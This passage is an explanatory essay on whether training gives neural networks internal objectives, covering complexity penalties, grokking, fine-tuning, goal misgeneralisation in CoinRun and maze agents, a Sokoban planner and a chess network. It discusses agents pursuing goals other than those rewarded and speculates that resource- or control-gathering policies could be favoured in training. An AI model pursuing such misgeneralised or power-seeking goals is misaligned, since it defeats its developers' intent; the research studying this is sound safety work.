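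Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They use *regret*, the gap between a policy's average return and the best possible one, in place of loss. Their theorem describes an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all parameter settings and updates it after every episode. After n episodes, the learner favours the type of policy with the lowest value of

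nG + λ log n,

where G is the regret and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose one policy has a λ of 20 and another has a λ of 50, but the simpler one has 0.01 more regret. The learner favours the simpler policy for about the first 31,000 episodes and the better one after that.

When we divide the formula by n, an extra unit of λ counts as much as an extra (log n)/n of regret. This acts like a per-parameter penalty, but it shrinks with experience, from 0.0069 after 1,000 episodes to 0.000014 after a million. In the evolutionary model, when κ was equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, ε_P had to exceed 0.0014 for altruists to keep out a list of fixed actions. If storing one more action adds 1/2 to λ, the implicit penalty for that action drops below 0.0014 after about 2,800 episodes. Longer training would therefore favour the list, even if optimising carried no penalty.

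This comparison is rough. The size of the rewards affects the result, and the theorem assumes that each policy's regret stays fixed, whereas in a game it changes as the partner learns. The theorem also requires that no episode's return can exceed the best average return from the same starting point, which rules out many games of chance. Elliott and colleagues leave open how closely gradient descent resembles their idealised learner, though complexity rose as regret fell in a small gridworld.

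### One penalty on both the table and the planner

The evolutionary model has separate penalties for storing actions and for optimising, and the simulations usually set the penalty for optimising far lower. A neural network has to store its search procedure in the same kind of parameters as everything else, so a penalty on parameters applies to the search procedure too.

But running the procedure may incur no penalty, since engineers also fix the number of operations in advance. Training then does not penalise the computation that ε_R represents, up to that limit, unless developers penalise the number of steps an agent takes before acting.

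Suppose a training run involves K contexts, and storing a response to one context takes 20 parameters, including those needed to recognise the context. A planner takes 5,000 parameters, and its objective takes another 20. If the planner can see everything it needs to know about each context, it takes 5,020 parameters in total, and the two are equal when

20K = 5,020, so K = 251.

But the planner may also have to store facts about each context, such as the payoffs. If these take 15 parameters per context, the two parameter counts are equal when 20K = 5,020 + 15K, so K is 1,004.

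| Contexts | Table | Planner that sees the facts | Planner that stores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 5,020 | 5,050 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 5,020 | 6,520 |
| 251 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 8,785 |
| 1,004 | 20,080 | 5,020 | 20,080 |

The break-even point does not depend on the size of the penalty, because the same penalty multiplies both sides. In the evolutionary model, raising ε_P while keeping ε_R fixed always helped the utility maximiser against a list of two actions. With a single penalty, increasing it helps the table below 251 contexts and the planner above 251. DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations had two games, so the penalty would strongly favour the table in a network that had to learn to plan from scratch.

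The size of the penalty matters if one of the two performs better. Suppose there are 500 contexts and the table earns 0.0014 more on average. The planner has 4,980 fewer parameters, so it wins if the penalty is above about 0.0000003 per parameter. With 100 contexts, the planner has 3,020 more parameters than the table and loses at any penalty.

A policy can also save space by behaving in much the same way everywhere. Elliott and colleagues suggest that in a wide range of environments, a policy that always gathers resources or control might be simpler than a set of policies each tailored to one environment, so training could favour it even if its regret is higher. They do not test this. Such a policy might have an objective, or it might follow a fixed rule, such as "first collect whatever is within reach".

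### When memorising needs larger weights

Experiments on small networks have found a similar break-even point between memorising examples and learning a general method. In 2021, researchers found that a network can learn its training examples perfectly, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get the new ones right. They named this *grokking*. A standard task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network sees only some of them in training.

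In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay to competition between two mechanisms, or *circuits*, inside the network. One memorises the examples, and the other calculates the answer for any pair. Each circuit scores every possible answer, and training lowers the loss by raising the right answer's score. Raising that score usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces the same scores with smaller weights.

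1. The network learns the memorising circuit first, because it is quicker to learn.
2. The general circuit then develops more slowly.
3. If the general circuit is more efficient, training can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising one. Performance on new pairs then improves.

A memorising circuit has to fit each additional example, whereas a general circuit already gives the right answer. Memorising should therefore need larger weights as the dataset grows, while the general method should not. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that the general method produced nearly all of their scores. For a given score, the weights grew with the number of examples in the networks trained on random answers and stayed the same size in the others.

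The two circuits should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on every pair until they had learned the general method, then on only some of the pairs. Below a certain number of pairs, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. That number was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, much as the break-even point in the planner example does not depend on the size of the penalty. They also trained 200 networks from scratch on datasets slightly above the estimated critical size, and at least six ended with middling accuracy, apparently using both circuits.

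Some networks generalise late without weight decay, so it is not the whole explanation. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent has other biases with a similar effect. Their account also requires a clear gap between the two kinds of circuit, whereas a language model combines many abilities that vary in efficiency and speed of learning.

Later work supports part of the account. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that once a network fits its training data, weight decay makes training approximately minimise the size of the weights while maintaining that fit. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found weight decay to be a main cause of the shift from memorising to generalising. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), however, describes a study in which networks kept memorising when weight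 decay was too weak and could not form the general method when it was too strong. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that generalisation can also collapse late in a very long training run.

Other experiments suggest that weight decay helps for a different reason. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, noticed that a network that has learned every training example can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores. Eventually the right answer's score is so much larger than the others that the computer rounds the others away. The loss on those examples is then exactly zero, and learning stops. Prieto and colleagues replaced the formula that turns scores into probabilities with one that avoids these rounding errors. Networks trained on 40 per cent of the pairs then generalised without weight decay, even though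 their weights grew considerably.

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) removed weight decay from a network that had already learned to handle nested brackets. The general method survived, though the network stored it less compactly. This is compatible with Varma and colleagues' result, because they kept weight decay and removed data. These experiments indicate that penalising weights can favour a general method over memorising, but finding a general method in a network does not prove that a penalty produced it.

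A network can learn a general method without having an internal objective. The network that adds numbers computes a formula and does not choose among options, so it is more like the agent that plays 1/(2 − κ) in every externality game than like a utility maximiser. Circuit efficiency can explain why a network would stop using a lookup table, but it does not favour an objective over a formula.

### Training that starts from a capable model

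In the planner example, most of the penalty comes from building the planner. For a new task, developers now usually start from a *pretrained* language model, which has already learned to predict large amounts of text, instead of training one from scratch. They then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on that task. If the pretrained model can already plan, fine-tuning only has to direct that ability at the new task.

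The method then determines what a penalty applies to. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, so it still applies to the whole model. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original weights and learns a correction to them, so any penalty on the learned parameters applies only to the correction. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 correction to it is the product of two thin tables with 4,096 × 8 entries each, which gives 65,536 parameters in total.

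The change can be very small. Urdshals and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which training 200 parameters gave a language model about 90 per cent of the performance it reached when all 335 million were fine-tuned. If directing an existing planner at a new set of tasks took 200 parameters, the planner would match the table at ten contexts instead of 251.

But a pretrained model also has many ready-made habits, such as ways of answering common questions. If one of these fits the new task, using it may require an even smaller change than directing the planner. Fine-tuning therefore favours rules and objectives that are already close to the starting point. Among objectives, it favours those the model already represents, which may not include the selection criterion.

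When developers fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, they often penalise changes in the model's output probabilities. This penalty depends only on behaviour, so a rule and an objective that produce the same outputs in training incur the same penalty, even if one takes more storage than the other.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, showed that a network that has already learned a general solution can learn a similar task from less data. Their network had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It then quickly learned the same task for 107, but immediately forgot the old one unless they also trained it to match the original network's outputs. With that extra training, it did well with only 10 per cent of the number pairs for the new task, while networks trained from scratch failed with 25 per cent or less.

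They also used the first network as a teacher for a new one. Without the teacher, a new network trained on 20 per cent of the pairs for 107 had not generalised after 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. With the teacher, it generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its weights were growing. In these experiments, knowledge from earlier training mattered more than the penalty.

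Varma and colleagues' networks also began with a general solution, but lost it when training continued on too few examples. Weight decay applied to all of their weights, so keeping the general circuit still added to the penalty. In low-rank fine-tuning, the weights that hold such a circuit are frozen and add no further penalty, although the low-rank correction can still override the circuit.

### Can agents trained together see each other's objectives?

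Even if a penalty favours an internal objective, the altruism and spite in the evolutionary model also require partners to respond to that objective. When preferences are hidden and agents meet at random, selection favours agents that maximise their own payoffs. Agents in training usually observe their partners' actions, but not their parameters or reward functions. Developers could let agents read each other's parameters, but the agents would still have to work out what objective, if any, those parameters encode.

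A partner can infer an agent's objective from its behaviour over time, as the Bayesian Reciprocator did using an inference method its designers had built in. A partner can also respond to behaviour without knowing the reason for it, provided that the behaviour lasts.

A commitment to extra effort may not last in ordinary reinforcement learning, because each update treats the partner's current policy as part of the environment. Suppose two agents play the externality game with κ = 0.5, and one exerts an effort of 0.727 while the other exerts 0.667. The first agent could raise its payoff immediately by cutting back, at a rate of 0.12 per unit of effort. Training therefore reduces the extra effort, although the partner would have responded to it by working harder. If the partner has memory and can respond within the same episode, its response affects the first agent's reward, so training can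 favour commitment.

The economists' models avoid this problem by assuming that behaviour changes faster than preferences. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, tested what difference this assumption makes. Their players repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting, and each strategy gave the probability of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round. Players occasionally tried a slightly altered strategy and kept it if it served their objective better.

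Selfish learners aimed only to increase their own payoff. The other learners aimed to raise the total when the two players' payoffs were about equal, and mostly to reduce the difference when the payoffs were unequal. In one game, cooperating reduced a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other's by 2. Two selfish learners usually settled on mutual defection and ended in mutual cooperation in only about 6 per cent of runs. When just one of the two had the other learning rule, most pairs ended up cooperating.

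The second kind of learner succeeds by giving its partner a reason to cooperate. When both players are defecting, their payoffs are equal, so it tries to raise the total and starts cooperating occasionally, even though this lowers its own payoff. It can then make its cooperation depend on what the partner does. Once it finds a strategy that gives a selfish partner a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting, the partner learns to cooperate too. In another game, where players averaged a payoff of 4 each by taking turns to cooperate and 3 by always cooperating, such pairs usually learned to take turns.

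The learner's concern for equality protects it against exploitation. If it falls behind, it will accept a lower payoff as long as its partner loses more. In effect, it combines altruism towards equals with conditional spite.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete. When players changed their learning rules about as often as their strategies, selfish learning had the advantage. When the rules changed more slowly, the other kind of learner could invade selfish populations in many of the classic games. Training might meet the second condition if developers gave agents different reward functions, let them adapt to each other, and kept the reward functions that led to the highest final scores. A single run that adjusts a network's objective and behaviour together is less likely to meet it.

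The experiment supports the conclusion that concern for others can win if selection acts on objectives slowly enough for partners to adapt to them. It does not show that altruism or spite would develop on its own in networks trained together. The players were not neural networks, and McAvoy and colleagues gave them their objectives and did not penalise complexity.

Cooperation can also arise without visible objectives if agents train with copies of themselves. Suppose a developer repeatedly runs the externality game with κ = 0.5, pairing each agent with a copy of itself, and keeps the agent with the highest score. Each agent meets only its own type, so the index of assortativity σ is 1 and the best effort is 1, with a payoff of 0.5. If each copy instead adjusts its own effort while treating the other's as fixed, both settle at 0.667 and get 0.444. An agent that always plays 1 would score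 as high as a full altruist, so this method selects for cooperative behaviour but not for an objective behind it.

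## What experiments on trained networks show

If the implicit penalty on complexity shrinks as a network gains experience, simple policies should appear early in training and later give way to complicated ones that score slightly better. Several experiments have found this pattern. Most of them compare a general method with a memorised one, or one destination with another, and do not test whether the network has an objective. A few studies have searched for an objective inside networks that play puzzle games and chess.

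### General methods that give way to memory

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on a fixed set of D tasks. In the simplest of their three settings, each task is an urn that holds balls of several colours in fixed proportions. The transformer receives a series of draws from one urn, without a label identifying the urn, and predicts the next ball.

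One way to do this is to remember the D training urns and work out which of them the draws probably came from. Wurgaft and colleagues call this the memorising predictor. Their general predictor allows for any proportions and relies mostly on colour counts. Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one 90 per cent red and the other 10 per cent red. After one red ball, the memorising predictor gives an 82 per cent chance that the next ball is red, while the general predictor gives 67 per cent. The memorising predictor is more accurate on the training urns, but it fails on new ones. If 60 of the first 100 balls from a new urn are red, the general predictor gives red a chance of about 60 per cent. The memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to the first training urn, and so gives red a 90 per cent chance.

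The transformers memorised when there were few tasks and generalised when there were many. In between, they generalised first and drifted back to memorising as training went on. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a formula for the log-odds of the memorising predictor over the general one after N training steps:

η = γN^(1−a)·ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. ΔK is its disadvantage in complexity, estimated by running ordinary compression programs on each predictor's code and data. The memorising predictor's data include the list of tasks, so ΔK grows with D. The constant γ sets how fast evidence builds up, and a (between 0 and 1) makes later steps count for less than early ones. A third constant, b, is the power to which each complexity is raised before subtraction. The network's prediction should be a mixture of the two predictors,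 with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising one. This weight is 50 per cent when η is 0 and 88 per cent when η is 2.

Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorising takes over:

N* = (ΔK/γΔL)^(1/(1−a)).

For example, if a is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 10, the switch happens after 10,000 steps. If adding tasks doubles ΔK, it happens after 40,000. Adding tasks also makes the two predictors more alike, and if that halves ΔL as well, the switch happens after 160,000. In the experiments, the time to the switch also grew faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that with enough tasks a network might never switch.

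The formula fits closely, although it has only three adjustable constants and uses no information about the network's weights. Across 72 sets of conditions, the average R² was 0.97 in the linear regression setting, where 1 is a perfect fit. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was also 0.97 in the urn setting, and the two agreed 92 per cent of the time in a classification setting.

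The drift back to memorising is the reverse of what happened in the experiments on grokking, where networks moved from memorising to a general method. Both circuits in those networks could fit the training examples perfectly, so efficiency could decide between them. In Wurgaft and colleagues' settings, the memorising predictor has an advantage in training, and a complexity penalty can only delay the drift towards it. The list of actions in the evolutionary model also had an advantage, in payoff, and it kept out the altruists unless ε_P was larger than that advantage.

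Wider networks also used their extra capacity to memorise more tasks, whereas Hubinger and colleagues expected larger networks to reach a search procedure more easily. The fitted power b fell as the networks grew wider, which suggests that larger networks penalise complexity less.

These results are about general procedures rather than goals, since the general predictor estimates what an urn contains and doesn't prefer one colour to another. Wurgaft and colleagues chose settings in which two predictors explain nearly all of the behaviour, and they tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. They regard the simple link they assume between a predictor's compressed length and what a transformer needs to implement it as a crucial limitation.

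### Which feature a network uses

The amount of data can also change what a network responds to. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* tests its two-part account of learning by having a network sort images of handwritten digits into those below five and those above. A digit's colour is easy to learn and often correlates with the right answer. Its shape is harder to learn but more reliable. A small watermark can also help, but only if the network has memorised a set of arbitrary patterns.

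To estimate how many bits each feature takes to describe, the researchers trained networks on images in which only that feature was informative. They added up each network's extra loss on new examples until it had learned the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They used these estimates to calculate how much data it would take for one feature to replace another.

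In one experiment, the networks relied on colour when data were scarce and switched to shape, the feature their designers intended, when there were more. In another, they relied on shape at first and switched to the watermark as the data grew. Across variations of the task, the switching points predicted by the theory had a correlation of 0.976 with those observed. The networks gave up colour with less data when it was a less reliable guide, and needed more data to adopt the watermarks when there were more patterns to memorise. They switched gradually, although the theory assumes that a network uses one feature at a time.

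Neither a network that sorts digits nor one that predicts balls has an objective. But an agent also has to recognise whatever it is pursuing, so the same trade-off could affect which objective it learns, if it learns one.

### Up and left, then the corner, then the cheese

Elliott and colleagues observed a similar change in an agent. Their simulated mouse lives on an 11-by-11 grid with walls only around the edge, and it gets a reward for reaching cheese. The reward shrinks with every step by a *discount factor*. If the factor is 0.98, cheese reached in 10 steps is worth 0.83 and cheese reached in 20 is worth 0.68. In a proportion of the training levels, called the *share of varied levels*, the cheese can be anywhere. In the rest, it is in the top-left corner.

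The mouse kept to one way of behaving for a long time and then quickly changed to another. The table gives the average complexity of each stage across 25 training runs with a share of 0.6. The measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, which reflects how precisely the parameters have to be set.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Complexity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
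| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

In the first stage, the mouse wastes half its moves walking into the wall once it reaches the top or left edge. In the second stage it stops doing this, and in the third it no longer misses cheese below it or to its right.

Elliott and colleagues predicted such stages from their formula for regret and complexity. It also gives the critical number of episodes, n*, after which a better policy should replace a simpler one. If the two policies differ by δλ in complexity and by δG in regret, then

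n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

Between the second and third stages, δλ is about 202. If the corner-seeking mouse's regret were 0.1 higher than the cheese-seeking mouse's, the ratio would be 2,020 and n* would be about 20,000 episodes. If it were 0.01 higher, n* would be about 250,000.

The corner-seeking mouse loses reward only in varied levels, so δG is proportional to their share. If halving the share reduced δG from 0.1 to 0.05, n* would rise to about 43,000. With no varied levels, δG is zero and training does not push the mouse to stop heading for the corner.

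The order of the stages and the jumps in complexity between them match the theory. Elliott and colleagues also found that some mice skipped the second stage. When the discount factor was 0.99 and the share was 0.6 or 0.7, every mouse went straight from random moves to seeking the cheese. At that discount factor, delays matter less, so a mouse gains less by walking directly to the corner. The exact timing is less certain, because the formula describes an idealised learner. For non-optimal policies, it also requires an extra condition that researchers have to check case by case.

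In the third stage, the estimated complexity gradually fell while the mouse's behaviour stayed much the same. The network was storing the same policy in simpler ways. Two networks that behave identically can therefore receive different complexity penalties.

### Does the mouse want the corner?

It is hard to tell whether the corner-seeking mouse has a goal or follows a rule. On a grid without inner walls, every step up or left lies on a shortest path to the top-left corner. Both a mouse that wants to be in the corner and one that follows the rule "go up or left unless the edge is in the way" will take such steps. Moving the cheese or starting the mouse elsewhere won't distinguish them. Even the cheese-seeking mouse may be following a rule, since "go up if the cheese is higher, left if it is further left, and so on" gives a shortest path to the cheese from any square.

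Inner walls would distinguish a mouse that seeks the corner from one that only moves up or left, because the first would have to go round them, sometimes by moving down or right. Elliott and colleagues took their grid from an earlier environment in which each square had a 25 per cent chance of being a wall. In that environment, a square away from the edges has walls both above it and to its left one time in sixteen, and a wall blocks the way left along the top row one time in four, so a mouse that only moved up or left would often get stuck.

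*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used the term *goal misgeneralisation* for agents that remain capable in new situations but pursue something other than what training rewarded. The best-known agent in the paper played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

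This shows that the agent wasn't seeking the coin, but it might have been seeking the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. The network also had a second output, the *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall. An agent choosing actions to reach what its critic valued would have stopped there or gone back. This agent behaved more like one with a rule to go right and avoid obstacles.

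The researchers got a different result when they trained a mouse in mazes that always had the cheese in the upper right corner and then moved the cheese. The mouse still found its way to the corner. A rule about direction is not enough for this, because the path through a winding maze often leads away from the corner first, so the mouse had at least a general method for reaching a particular place. But we can't tell from this whether it represented the corner as a goal or had only learned how to get there from any square of any maze.

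Langosco and colleagues also used a formal test of whether an agent's path is better predicted by assuming that it was aiming for some square or that it was following an arbitrary fixed policy. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was goal-directed for an example path to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for an example in which the agent started from a new place and got stuck. The test uses only paths, so a network that had learned the way to the corner without representing it as a goal would also pass. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate an internal objective.

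### How much variety corrects the destination

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made agents much less likely to ignore it. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested much smaller shares of varied levels in the walled environment that Elliott and colleagues later simplified. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere reached about 10 per cent. They also proved that this can happen whenever such levels are rare enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that fails completely in 1 per cent of levels loses at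 most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible result may leave its behaviour unchanged. Elliott and colleagues' formula implies a delay for the same reason, since a small share of varied levels makes δG small.

In a second environment, the cheese usually sat on a dish, so the mouse could learn to head for the dish instead. Separating the two in 1 per cent of levels was enough to prevent this, even though the researchers had put six copies of the dish's position into the network's input to make the dish easier to notice. The reason may be that the corner never moves, so a mouse can learn to go there without looking for any object, whereas it has to find the dish in every maze.

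Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried choosing the training levels by regret. A second program searches for the levels where the mouse's regret is highest and trains the mouse more on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these are mostly levels with the cheese away from the corner, so those levels become a larger share of the training. Every version they tried worked in the corner environment when only 1 per cent of the original levels were varied. The best version, which used the highest possible return in each level, worked in every environment at every positive share of varied levels they tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

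Without that knowledge, the method has to estimate regret from the mouse's own attempts, which can go wrong. In a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, one regret-based version did worse than ordinary training. The method also requires a reliable reward in the rare levels, which designers may not have. And it corrects only what the agent ends up pursuing. A mouse that reaches the cheese after such training may be following a rule or pursuing a goal, just like the mouse that went to the corner.

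### Consistent preferences

An agent with an objective should be able to choose between things it has never had to choose between before, and its choices should be consistent with one another. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each of 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then trained most of them again with another object. Afterwards, they put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes not used in training.

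Brown and Young gave each object a score, and assumed that the more one object's score exceeds the other's, the more likely an agent is to go to the higher-scoring one. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent favoured in the rest. These predictions were right 89.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. So 24 scores described most of what an agent did with 276 pairs. Robson pointed out the same saving for an animal that stores a value for each food.

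The saving is in the researchers' description of the agent, though, and the agent itself may not store any such numbers. A network that steers towards whatever looks most like the object from its training would also choose consistently, because some objects resemble that object more than others do. The experiment does not distinguish this reflex from a utility, and Brown and Young did not look for a utility inside the networks.

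An agent's preferences depended on all of its training. After the second stage, it still valued features of its first object, even if the second object lacked them. If the two objects had a feature in common, such as shape, the agent learned to value that feature more strongly and the new colour much less. This makes sense because an agent that already heads for crosses, for example, can find a red cross without learning anything about red. Reversing the order of the two stages could lead to quite different preferences. Two agents trained on the same two rewards can therefore pursue different things, and a complexity penalty that ignores the starting point will not predict what each will pursue.

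### Plans in a box-pushing network

To find out whether an agent has an internal objective, researchers have to look inside the network. They have made the most progress with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The most studied network is recurrent and learned to play by reinforcement learning alone, without being given a planning program or a model of the game.

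Earlier studies used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal signals. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that probes could predict where the boxes would go, and that changing the signals changed the moves. But it found no sign that the network held several plans at once or had a mechanism for comparing their values. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that such networks, including one with a single layer that runs nine times before each move, gradually refine their plans.

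In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the planning procedure. The network's memory consists of 96 maps of the board, called *channels*. Of these, 59 are *path channels*, which represent the paths that the boxes and the player will take. For example, a strong signal on a square in one channel means that a box on that square will later move down. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

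The network builds a plan in roughly this way:

1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few squares, so that another path can form.
4. If two paths take the same box in different directions, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one.

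In the last step, the network compares alternative paths. The 2024 study had not found this step. When Taufeeque and colleagues disabled the connections that carry it out, both paths stayed active.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network has an internal objective and is an example of the kind of learned agent Hubinger and colleagues described. They point to the signals in the path channels, which act like estimates of how good each move is. These estimates differ slightly from the reward. In training, the network loses 0.1 for every step, so a path that is ten steps longer earns 1 less reward, but the signals do not get weaker on longer paths. The network usually picks the shorter path because the two ends of a short path meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

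This is the best evidence so far of an internal objective that arose in training without anyone designing it, and that differs slightly from the selection criterion. The extent to which it counts as an objective depends on how strictly we read the definition. The network represents where the targets are and compares paths. But its preference for paths that end on a target comes from the connections that start and extend paths, and the researchers did not find a separate measure of success that the network uses, so the goal seems to be built into the planning procedure.

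The network is also a compact planner, because it uses the same small sets of weights on every square of the board and needs no extra parameters to plan on a larger one. Although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, it solved a 40 by 40 level once Taufeeque and colleagues made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. A list of responses to small boards would not have solved that level. However, engineers had designed the network to reuse its weights in this way, so a planner needed few parameters from the start. The study did not vary a complexity penalty, so it doesn't show that compression led the network to plan.

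Planning also takes computation. Taufeeque and colleagues report that earlier researchers found the network solved 4.7 per cent more levels when it processed the first position ten times before moving. A penalty on running time would discourage this extra processing, and Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that such a penalty would disfavour internal optimisers in general.

### A chess network that overrules its own look-ahead

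The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a neural network whose *policy* output gives a probability for each move and whose *value* output predicts the result of the game. The engine normally combines these outputs with a search through many possible continuations, but the policy also plays well on its own. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) showed that it does so partly by looking ahead. In positions that require foresight, the network represents moves it will make later, and these representations affect its choice of the next move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varies a great deal with the position.

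Looking ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer favoured the right move but the network's final choice was wrong. The network solved 23,601 puzzles by similar criteria, so such failures are not rare. Nearly half of the puzzles it failed this way end in checkmate.

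The look-ahead was still working in these positions, but the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves. The right move usually belonged to a line involving a sacrifice, and the network tended to play a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal signals to counteract this preference for safety, it found the right move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. They also checked that the network's training target would have put almost all of its weight on the solution, so the network had not learned the mistake from its target.

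These puzzles resemble the later tests of Packard and McGaugh's rats, which still knew where the food was but turned the way they always had. The chess network has both a procedure for working out good moves and a general habit of playing safe, and the habit sometimes overrides the procedure. Training may therefore produce both rules and objectives in the same network. Playing safe is usually good chess, so training puts little pressure on the network to lose the habit.

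The value output comes closest to an objective, since it estimates the result that the engine is designed to achieve. In 97.0 per cent of the puzzles that the network got wrong in this way, it gave the position after the right move a higher value than the position after the policy's move. So the policy does not simply pick the move with the highest value, just as the CoinRun agent did not stop where its critic's estimate was highest. Comparing moves by value requires running the network on the position that follows each move. The search program does this, so the complete engine does choose moves by their expected result, but its designers wrote the search program themselves.
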